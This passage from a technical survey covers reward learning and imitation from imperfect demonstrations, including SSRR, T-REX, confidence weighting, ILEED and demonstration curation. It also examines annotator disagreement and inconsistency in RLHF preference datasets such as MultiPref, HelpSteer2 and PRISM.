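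Chen and colleagues measured how noise affects the performance of well-trained programs in ten simulated tasks. Performance typically followed an S-shaped curve, whose position and steepness differed between tasks. On average, this type of curve explained 99.6% of the variation, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption.

Their replacement, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), therefore estimates the curve for each task. A standard IRL method first produces an initial guess at the reward and a policy that imitates the demonstrator. SSRR runs this policy at many noise levels, scores the runs with the initial reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward network so that each run's total reward matches the height of the curve at that noise level. The loss is the squared difference, (R(run) − curve(noise))², so the network learns how much worse a run is,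 not just that it is worse.

On three simulated robots, the correlation between the learned and true rewards rose from about 0.75 with D-REX to 0.95 with SSRR. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 263%, 292% and 341% of the average demonstration's reward, while D-REX's earned 149%, 139% and 189%. The curve accounts for only part of the improvement, because Chen and colleagues also changed how they generated the noisy runs. On the hopping robot, both methods had correlations near zero when they used runs from a simple copy of the demonstrator. With the new runs, D-REX reached 0.88 and SSRR 0.94.

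They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations, in which a person guided the arm by hand. The robot succeeded on 75% of its strokes, and its successful strokes were 32% faster than the demonstrations. But SSRR still assumes that noise makes behaviour worse, and its first guess comes from a method that treats the demonstrator as nearly optimal. It would misread the tightly stacked bowls for the same reason as D-REX.

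### When the ranker is the problem

Human rankings avoid that mistake if the ranker can recognise a good result. A demonstrator who never learned to stack bowls properly can still see which ones came out dirty. Since their clumsiness doesn't affect the ranking, the learner can use it to correct the errors in their runs.

If the demonstrator's judgement is wrong, the ranking will be wrong too. Someone who wrongly believes a rack is broken will probably rank the loads that use it lowest if they do the ranking before the machine has run. Seeing the clean plates first might correct that belief, but how they rank an evening spent scrubbing the greasy pan may still depend on the time of day. The method tolerated 15% errors in the hopping robot test, but those errors were random swaps, so the result applies only to slips.

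Rankers may also want different things. Suppose one person training the soup robot has a = 1 and b = 3, while another has a = 1 and b = 1. They agree on five of the six comparisons among the four runs. They disagree only about whether a distance of 6 with 3 spills is better than a distance of 4 with 2, the one comparison that shows how they trade distance against spills. Disagreement on one pair in six is similar to the level of noise T-REX can tolerate. A learner that treated it as noise would discard the only evidence that the two people have different priorities.

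When there are equal numbers of both kinds of ranker, the best fit to all the votes is b = 2a, which makes the disputed runs equally good and matches neither group's priorities. A majority vote would instead adopt the priorities of the larger group. Brown and colleagues could safely use majority votes for Atari because the game score determined which votes were wrong, but no such score exists for how much spilled soup a faster delivery is worth.

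### Work since 2025

Recently, researchers have mostly tried to use fewer rankings or to make automatic ones more reliable. *TROFI* (2025) ranks only some of the runs in a large collection, uses T-REX to train a reward network on them, and labels the rest with that network. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies T-REX to rough rankings or ratings of business AI agents' runs, then uses the recorded data to improve the policy.

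In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) adapted D-REX to capture-the-flag and also tested their method with robot boats on the Charles River in Boston. D-REX's rule for choosing segments favours rewards that only rise during a run, but a team's position can get worse during a contest. SPLASH therefore compares whole runs and adds a term to the loss function so that a lost game ends with a lower reward than it began with. It also discards any pair in which the noisier run got the better score or result. This removes some of the pairs in which noise didn't worsen performance, but it works only for tasks that have a score or a clear result.

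*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) infers different levels of skill from a mixed set of demonstrations. It avoids artificial noise because performance on complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, found that the learned reward can be wrong depending on which comparisons were collected, even when every comparison is correct and the features are clearly separate. Suppose there are three actions, A, B and C, and only A is worth anything. One demonstrator always chooses A, two choose B 99% of the time and A otherwise, and a fourth always chooses C. The ranker correctly places each of the first three above the fourth. A T-REX-style learner with a total reward of 1 to divide among the actions gives all of it to B, because that fits two of the comparisons well, while giving it all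 to A would fit only one well. Two more correct comparisons, placing the perfect demonstrator above each of the B-choosers, would move all the reward to A.

Their alternative replaces the ranking with a limit on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best policy, and keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit. This also works for demonstrators who can't be ranked because they are equally good overall but skilled at different things. In one test, each simulated demonstrator knew a single shortcut through a maze. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss from using the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the loss from a standard method that models demonstrators as noisy choosers stayed at about 0.55. However, the designer has to supply the limits and may not know how good each demonstrator is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose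 limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, which again requires a way to measure it.

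## How can demonstrations be weighted by confidence or skill?

A ranking shows which of two runs was better, but not how much a robot that learns by copying should copy from each. Designers can give good demonstrations more weight in training and bad ones less or none. They can get the weights from people's scores for some of the actions, from a small ranking, or from an estimate of each demonstrator's skill. In simulations, this often works well if people's errors are random and the task has one best policy. If skilled people do the task in different ways, the weighting can remove one of those ways.

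### Scoring a few actions

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) define a confidence score as the probability that an action came from an optimal policy rather than a worse one. They argue that scores are often easier to get than good demonstrations, because a basketball fan who plays badly can still recognise good play.

Let p(x) be the share of the recordings in which people take action x, r(x) its confidence score, and α the share of all the recordings that came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then gives the share of x under the optimal policy:

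p(x | optimal) = r(x) · p(x) / α.

Each action should therefore have a weight of r(x)/α, and the average score provides an estimate of α.

Suppose 60% of people put cutlery in a dishwasher with the handles up (action A) and 40% with the handles down (action B), and a scorer gives A a confidence of 0.3 and B a confidence of 0.9. The average confidence is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

| | A: handles up | B: handles down |
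|---|---|---|
| Share of the recordings | 60% | 40% |
| Confidence | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Share after weighting | 33% | 67% |

Scoring every action would take a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues' first method, 2IWIL, needs scores for only a small part of the data. It trains a classifier on the scored and unscored actions and uses it to predict the missing scores. It then trains the robot by adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to tell the robot's actions from the weighted demonstrations and the robot learns to act so that the network can't tell them apart.

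Their other method, IC-GAIL, weights each scored action by 1 − r(x) to estimate what the bad demonstrations look like, without predicting the missing scores. It mixes these with the robot's own actions and trains the robot until the mixture matches the full set of recordings. In the cutlery example, bad demonstrations of A make up 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the recordings. Since A makes up 60% in total, the robot, whose actions are 54% of the mixture, has to supply the other 18 points. It therefore chooses A 18/54 = 33% of the time, as before. This method avoids errors from predicted scores, but the robot learns slowly if few of the demonstrations are good, because its own actions are then a small part of the mixture.

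Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on simulated robots. A third of the demonstrations came from a fully trained program and the rest from two partly trained ones. A classifier that stood in for a human scored 20% of the data. Both methods did much better than ordinary adversarial imitation, although the gains were smaller for a two-legged walker. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL generally ended with better policies.

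Adding random noise to the scores did little harm in a test with a four-legged robot. But the noise averaged zero, so the result applies to careless scorers, not to a scorer who always scores the same kind of action too low.

### Learning the weights

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, point out that a cautious person may score a demonstration lower than an optimistic person would. If the cautious scorer halves every score, α also halves and the weights stay the same. But if the scorer subtracts 0.2 from every score, B's share after weighting rises from 67% to 82%.

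Their method, CAIL, learns the weights from a ranking of a few demonstrations. It uses an inner loss, which measures how well the robot imitates the weighted demonstrations, and an outer loss, which measures how well the reward function it has learned reproduces the ranking. If θ stands for the robot's parameters and w for the weights, each round has three updates:

1. θ′ = θ − μ · ∇L_inner(θ, w), a trial update with the current weights.
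2. w ← w − η · ∇L_outer(θ′), which changes the weights so that the trial update would have fitted the ranking better.
3. θ ← θ − μ · ∇L_inner(θ, w), the real update with the new weights.

Here μ and η are the step sizes. An action loses weight if copying it makes the learned reward disagree with the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues took demonstrations from programs at several levels of training or from paths they designed, and ranked only 5% of the demonstrations. CAIL had the highest average reward in all four main tests, including one with a real robot arm. Its lead over the next best method was statistically significant on the real arm (p = 0.02) and a simulated reaching task, but not on a four-legged robot (p = 0.14) or a simulated arm (p = 0.10). The lead on the four-legged robot became significant when the researchers removed the optimal demonstrations from the data. The comparison was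 somewhat unfair to 2IWIL, because the researchers had no real confidence scores to give it and used evenly spaced numbers based on the ranking instead.

Another way to save effort is to reuse scores from an easier setting. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) start with scored demonstrations from one environment, such as a simulator, and unscored ones from another, such as a real robot. They train two networks to map both kinds of demonstration into a shared representation, and a third to predict confidence from that representation. To align the representations, they match sequences of several steps as well as single steps. For example, a robot making a burger always puts down the bottom bun before the lettuce, which helps to identify both steps. The method works only if the actions in the two environments correspond,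 and it transfers the scorer's preferences along with their knowledge.

### Estimating skill without scores

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use no scores or rankings, only a record of who gave each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, estimates the best policy and everyone's skill at the same time. The skill of person i in situation s is

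ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ),

where f(s) lists how much each of several hidden abilities matters in that situation, ωᵢ lists how good the person is at each, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The person's probability of choosing action a is then

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n,

where π* is the best policy and n is the number of possible actions. If there are four places to put a glass and the best policy always uses the top rack, someone with a skill of 0.8 puts it there 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 85% of the time. ILEED adjusts π*, f and ω together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, so people who often agree with the estimated policy gain more influence over it.

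ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average gain of 7% and a maximum of 60%. In one test, three simulated demonstrators each knew how to do one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, while ILEED combined their abilities and earned 0.70. This was the only experiment that used a separate skill level for each situation, because in the others, doing so brought no improvement over using a single skill level per demonstrator.

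The researchers also tested ILEED on real human data. They divided about 10 million online chess games into five groups by the players' ratings, and ILEED's skill estimates for endgames put the groups in the correct order. Another test used demonstrations from six people who steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Two of the operators were labeled "better", two "okay" and two "worse", and each pair supplied 100 demonstrations.

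| Demonstrations used | Success with the best rival imitation method | Success with ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse operators only | 39% | 47% |
| Okay operators only | 45% | 53% |
| Better operators only | 66% | 73% |
| Worse and better | 73% | 77% |
| All six operators | 78% | 78% |

ILEED's advantage was largest when the operators had similar skill, and it disappeared when all six were included. If the advantage came from telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should have been largest for the mixed data. Both methods also did better with everyone's demonstrations than with only the better operators', so the less skilled operators' data was still useful.

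Skill isn't always identifiable. Suppose everyone puts glasses on the top rack 85% of the time and in each of three other places 5% of the time. Everyone has a skill of 0.8 if the best policy is to use the top rack every time, but a skill of 1 if the best policy is to use it 85% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the best policy under certain conditions, including that it is given in advance the abilities each situation requires.

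### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

In one of ILEED's simulated tests, a robot had to avoid obstacles, and only one of the ten demonstrators was competent. Ordinary imitation scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91. ILEED could identify the competent demonstrator because the other nine acted at random, so their errors didn't form a consistent alternative policy.

The result would probably be very different if the nine had all made the same mistake. If nine people out of ten stack their bowls too tightly, tight stacking best explains the data as a whole, so ILEED would rate the nine as highly skilled and the one careful person as low-skilled.

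*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) describes a similar failure in BCND, a method that uses the robot's own policy as a source of confidence. An action gets more weight if the robot is already likely to choose it. Suppose 60% of the recordings show tight stacking and 40% careful stacking, and the robot begins by copying those proportions. In a simplified version of the method, weighting the recordings by the robot's probabilities raises its probability of tight stacking to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. A second round raises it to 77%, and after ten rounds it reaches 99%.

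Wang and colleagues instead train the robot to move away from demonstrations that resemble its current behaviour. An untrained robot behaves badly, so they expect the demonstrations that resemble its behaviour early on to be mostly bad. This could help with clumsy demonstrations, but there is no reason to expect an untrained robot to stack bowls the way a person with a bad habit does.

### When a different style looks like a mistake

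A confidence score measures how likely an action is to have come from the optimal policy, and ILEED's skill score measures how close a person is to that policy. Both assume that the same policy is best for everyone. That policy can vary its actions, such as by putting the handles up 60% of the time, but it can't always put them up for one person and always put them down for another.

Suppose both ways of loading cutlery get it equally clean. Some people put the handles up so that nobody touches the end that goes in the mouth, while others put them down so that they can tell forks from spoons. A scorer who prefers the handles down gives A 0.3 and B 0.9, and weighting by these scores cuts A's share from 60% to 33%, just as it would if A were a mistake. A robot that always takes the most common action would switch from putting the handles up to putting them down. More scores from the same person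 would only make the classifier match that person's taste more closely. If the designer then recorded the robots' behaviour, had the same person score it and trained new robots on the results, A's share would fall to 14%, and after another round to 5%.

ILEED has no scorer, but it can treat a minority in much the same way. Suppose six people always put the handles up and four always put them down. If those are the only two possible actions, ILEED's formula fits best when the best policy is always to put the handles up and the four who put them down have no skill. The model would then treat four perfectly consistent people as if they chose at random, with equal probability of up or down.

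With six or more possible actions, random choice no longer explains such consistent behaviour well. The formula then fits best when everyone is fully skilled and the best policy is to put the handles up 60% of the time. A robot that followed this policy would load the cutlery the wrong way 40% of the time for the first six people and 60% of the time for the other four.

### Limits instead of weights

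The limits that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use in place of rankings can also replace weights. If εₖ is the most reward that demonstrator k can lose compared with the best policy, a reward function R remains possible if

J(best, R) − J(demonstrator k, R) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k,

where J is the reward that a policy earns under R. Another demonstrator can rule out more reward functions but can never bring one back. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the remaining reward functions can be close to the right ones even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' behaviour covers enough of the task.

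They tested this on a language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling the right tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew how to use one tool and got the others wrong. The learned model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, and this rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. A standard method that models demonstrators as noisy choosers preferred the correct answer 32% of the time, because it rewarded whatever the demonstrators did often, and most of that was wrong.

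This method can treat the two cutlery groups more evenly. Suppose the handles-up position has a reward of x and the handles-down position a reward of 1 − x. The designer sets everyone's limit at 0.1, so neither group counts as unskilled. The handles-up group's choices then imply that x is at least 0.45, and the handles-down group's choices imply that it is at most 0.55. If the designer had judged the handles-down group unskilled and set its limit at 1, x could be anything from 0.45 to 1.

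But Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues still look for one reward function for everyone. With equal limits, both groups appear nearly indifferent under the remaining reward functions, although each might care a great deal. From these functions, the researchers pick the one that best separates the average demonstrator from a policy known to be worse. If that policy is a coin toss, the six people who choose A outweigh the four who choose B, so x becomes 0.55. A robot that maximised this reward would always put the handles up.

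### Choosing which robot demonstrations to keep

Since 2025, many roboticists have used a simpler approach called curation, which removes demonstrations with low scores before training. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven automatic scores on demonstrations of a simulated robot picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations, either with disturbances such as shaking and early endings or by making the robot drop the object on the way.

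| | Shaking and similar disturbances | Dropping the object |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the spoiled data | 55% | 36% |
| Success after the best curation | 71% | 48% |
| Success with clean data only | 72% | 63% |

The score that worked best on the disturbances was no better than chance at identifying demonstrations with dropped objects. A score based on smoothness usually rated the demonstrations with drops above the clean ones. Bedi's explanation is that random disturbances roughly cancel out over many demonstrations, while dropping the object teaches the robot a particular wrong action. The experiment had only three repetitions, and Bedi chose the two kinds of defect to show this contrast, but the pattern fits the distinction between slips and systematic bias. In a follow-up, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), Bedi used a different score for each phase of a task. This strategy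 was never the best of the three compared and was the worst on two of three tasks.

In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied real differences between human operators. They trained robots 267 times on different selections from sets of 300 successful demonstrations. No selection did significantly better than the full set after correction for the number of comparisons. The table shows results for the same nut-placing task that Beliaev and colleagues used.

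| Demonstrations kept | From better operators | From worse operators | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 75 at random | about 25 | about 25 | 63% |
| The 75 shortest | 60 | 3 | 63% |
| The 75 that added most variety | 2 | 51 | 42% |

Choosing mostly skilled operators did no better than choosing at random, although choosing mostly unskilled ones seems to have hurt performance. Operator skill can't explain all the differences in success, because two other selections with identical numbers from each skill group succeeded 47% and 58% of the time. Milder curation may still help. The best selection of 225 demonstrations succeeded 82% of the time, and its plausible effect ranged from a 1-point loss to a 6-point gain compared with using all the demonstrations.

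How researchers measure success can also make selecting demonstrations appear to help. Xu and colleagues first reported each robot's best result from several stages of training, with 50 test runs at each stage. By this measure, keeping only the 225 shortest demonstrations raised success from 77% to 87%. When they tested only the final version of the same robots, with 200 runs each, success was 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the shortest ones.

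Xu and colleagues tested a score from *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), which discards demonstrations whose movements have high spectral power. They showed that this score equals T² times the average squared distance of the robot's hand from the origin, where T is the number of recorded time steps. Shuffling the positions wouldn't change the score, so it can't measure smoothness. On the nut-placing task, it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.999. Such a score would penalise someone who carries glasses slowly to avoid breaking them.

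### Judging demonstrations by results

Some curation methods evaluate a demonstration by what happens when a robot copies it. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) train a robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and train a classifier to distinguish its successes from its failures. They then discard the demonstrations that look more like the failures. This raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points.

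All the original demonstrations had succeeded, so the method doesn't necessarily find human mistakes. For example, some people picked up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which worked for them but could make the spoon slip from the robot's grip. That risk is a good reason for the robot not to copy them, but it isn't evidence about their skill or preferences.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's successes and failures. A demonstration's score rises if it made the robot's actions in a successful run more likely and falls if it made the actions in a failed run more likely. On several simulated tasks, robots trained on CUPID's selections did as well as or better than those trained on a rival method's, although the rival's selections better matched human quality labels. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also defines a demonstration's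 quality by its contribution to performance.

Agia and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to separating style from skill. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the operator slid the bin into place, and in the rest they first picked it up and moved it. A robot trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin, so simple imitation had already dropped the less common method. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, the robot failed every time.

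The pick-up demonstrations were in the minority, but they showed the only approach that still worked reliably. Two methods that scored the quality of the demonstrations rated the pick-up ones as poor because their movements varied more, and the robots trained with these methods kept sliding the bin. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them. Its robots succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, over 25 test runs each.

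The results settled the question here because one method failed. If the weight had stayed where it was, both methods might have worked, and nothing in CUPID would have protected the minority's method. Cutlery also comes out clean whether the handles point up or down. If the robot could grip forks more easily with the handles down, an algorithm that scores demonstrations only by success would tend to discard the ones with the handles up.

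Researchers can also model differences between people as differences in style. *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2019) cites an early study in which pilots flew the same flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one flight and ignore the rest. *Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (2020) uses everyone's data by describing each person's style with a short list of numbers, which the robot estimates from how the person differs from the average demonstrator. A robot trained this way could put the handles up in one home and down in another. But if someone always stacks the bowls too tightly, the robot would learn to do that for them too, because it would treat the bad habit as part of their style.

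## How often do annotators disagree with each other and with themselves?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers agree about seven times in ten. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, agreed about 73% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a similar rate for AI-written research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

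These rates don't show whether the people who disagreed had made mistakes. Suppose all the experts prefer the same report in each pair, but slips cause 17% of their labels not to match their preferences (an error rate, ε, of 17%). Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of the time. Now suppose nobody slips (ε = 0), but in each pair 17% of the experts have a stable preference for the other report. Two experts still agree about 72% of the time.

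Showing the experts the same pairs again would distinguish slips from stable preferences. Each expert would repeat their earlier choice 72% of the time if slips caused all the disagreement, and every time if stable preferences did.

Agreement also varied by topic. The experts' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. Differences in taste could explain the lower agreement on the arts, but each person may also be less consistent when judging matters of taste.

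The same paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels. If the disagreement comes from slips, the limit is higher, because a model that always picked the better report would match 83% of the individual labels.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of disagreement in RLHF data. The researchers obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, annotators compared two answers and either marked one as slightly or significantly better or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated a one-point gap between two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

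Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was significant.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences both ways | 11% | 15% |
| Kappa, counting large gaps more heavily | 0.27 | 0.39 |

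The original public version of HelpSteer2 contains less annotator disagreement than the full data because it excludes the pairs with the most disagreement.

A diverging share of 39% may overstate how deeply annotators disagree, because it depends partly on how many annotators there are. If four people each had an error rate of 12% and otherwise agreed on everything, their votes would split on 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴, or 40%, of the pairs. This comparison is rough, since it ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but it shows that fairly rare slips can produce a split vote on a large share of the data.

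The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
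| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals matter more there. With samples this small, the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points.

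Three of the researchers then assigned causes of annotator disagreement to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58, so they often chose different sets.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotation errors. The audit supports the weaker claim that most diverging pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about. If an annotator preferred the shorter of two answers but clicked on the longer one, the researchers would see a split vote on answers of different lengths and could reasonably attribute the disagreement to length. They had no category for misclicks or careless reading, and they didn't ask the annotators to explain their choices or judge the pairs again.

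The researchers looked for causes of disagreement only in the diverging pairs, and a comparison group would have helped. Two chatbot answers often differ in length whether or not people disagree about them. If 40% of the pairs with unanimous votes also had a notable difference in length, finding that difference in 40% of the diverging pairs would not explain the disagreement.

The category of errors is also easy to misread because it covers the chatbot's mistakes, such as invented facts, which can lead to mistakes by the annotator. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked about an algorithm for finding a generator of a mathematical group, and one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who preferred that answer because it seemed correct made a factual error.

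These gaps matter because other researchers have built on the result. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank distinguish annotation errors, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction, from human label variation, where labels differ for valid reasons. They cite the audit as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. That figure seems to come from subtracting from 100% the share of disagreements that appear to have a reasonable cause, which Zhang and colleagues put at over 75%. The subtraction is valid only if annotators never make mistakes on pairs where there is also a good reason to disagree.

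### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions within each person's ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

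The most striking inconsistencies are hard to defend as preferences. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0 for harm. One request mentioned overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

The overall counts are less persuasive. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator may have just liked one answer better. The researchers report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure appears to come from a far larger pool, since a robustness check at the same level of similarity lists 43,933 pairs instead of 683. PRISM annotators normally rated several answers to each prompt, so many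 of those pairs could be ordinary comparisons between a good answer and a bad one.

The count for PluriHarms has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged only three of those pairs to be equivalent. In one of the other four, the first request asked how a school records pupils' grades, and the second asked what personal details, such as names, it records. About half the annotators rated the second request more than 15 points more harmful, as the researchers thought they should. Across the four non-equivalent pairs, about 106 of these expected gaps make up over 40% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies.

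A stricter count in the same paper excludes these. It includes 47 gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and 31 cases where someone rated the less harmful request at least 16 points higher. Together they make up 12% of the observations.

On the two reactor requests, 24% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the average rating fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. On two equivalent requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% had gaps that large, but the averages were 48 and 49. The individual differences nearly cancelled out for the app, as slips would, but not for the reactor, so collecting more ratings of one reactor request would not remove the effect of its wording. The reactor requests may also not have been equivalent, since "Maximize reactor power output" might sound to some people like an ordinary engineering goal.

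### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four kinds of annotator answer. They sorted 44 PRISM inconsistencies in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were identical.

| Type of answer | What produces it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | A correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, rated 89 and 15 | 25 |
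| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | An answer that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be settled yet | An answer agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

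The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on public opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on some issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. People without a real opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The researchers would treat the four types differently: train on genuine preferences, exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve how questions elicit constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen annotators when there are measurement artefacts. But the ratings alone don't identify the type. The researchers called an inconsistency a non-attitude mainly if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, so they put all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar remarks in that category. They acknowledge that other people might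 sort the cases differently.

The researchers sorted only inconsistent ratings, and people with settled views would mostly have given consistent ones. Finding a single genuine preference among the sorted ratings therefore doesn't show that genuine preferences are rare.

### Could the conversation explain the contradictions?

The same answer can deserve different ratings in different conversations. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants opened each conversation with a prompt of their choice and rated answers from up to four chatbots. They continued with the chatbot they had rated highest, rating two of its answers at each later turn. They used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and never saw the number it recorded.

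Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, answer and chatbot, but their filtering steps did not require the earlier conversation or the competing answers to match, so context could explain some of the differences in scores. A greeting might earn a low score next to three friendlier ones and a high score next to three refusals. Some of the 44 exchanges also clearly came from the middle of a conversation. One person wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" and rated the same polite reply 100 and 50. Another asked whether the chatbot wanted to change the topic and rated its agreement 90 and 59. A change of topic may be welcome after one discussion but seem evasive after another.

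The slider may have added noise too. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues concede that rating on a scale is more demanding than choosing, so the same person's scores vary somewhat. Four of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

Context doesn't explain well why someone would give a score of 47 to an answer that only repeats the question. It can't explain the PluriHarms results either, because its participants rated single requests outside any conversation. So the contradictions are real, but the PRISM figures don't reliably show how common they are.

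### Asking the same question twice

A cleaner test is to show people the same pair of answers again and hide their earlier choice, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did. For questions they had asked a chatbot in the past, participants compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

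This fits the noisy-choice formula, in which people are less reliable when the options are close. But the sample was only ten people, and even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some who didn't repeat their choice may have switched to a tie rather than to the other option.

People are also inconsistent within a single session. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants about two years later. Each talked with four chatbots at once, then ranked them and rated them on a slider. The highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. What participants said they would pay for each chatbot matched the ratings slightly better, at 72%. As with the student who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, people's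 answers depend partly on how the question is asked.

The same participants' general principles were much more stable. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 47% chose to edit the text, mostly in small ways. Agreeing with one's own old statement is also easier than making the same judgement twice. Even so, someone can consistently want chatbots to be factual and polite and still be unsure which of two factual, polite answers is better.

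People are more consistent at some tasks than at others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in the opposite order, no rating moved by more than one point. One point is a quarter of the scale and would still count as an inconsistency under a 15-point threshold, but no rating changed as much as some PRISM participants' ratings did.

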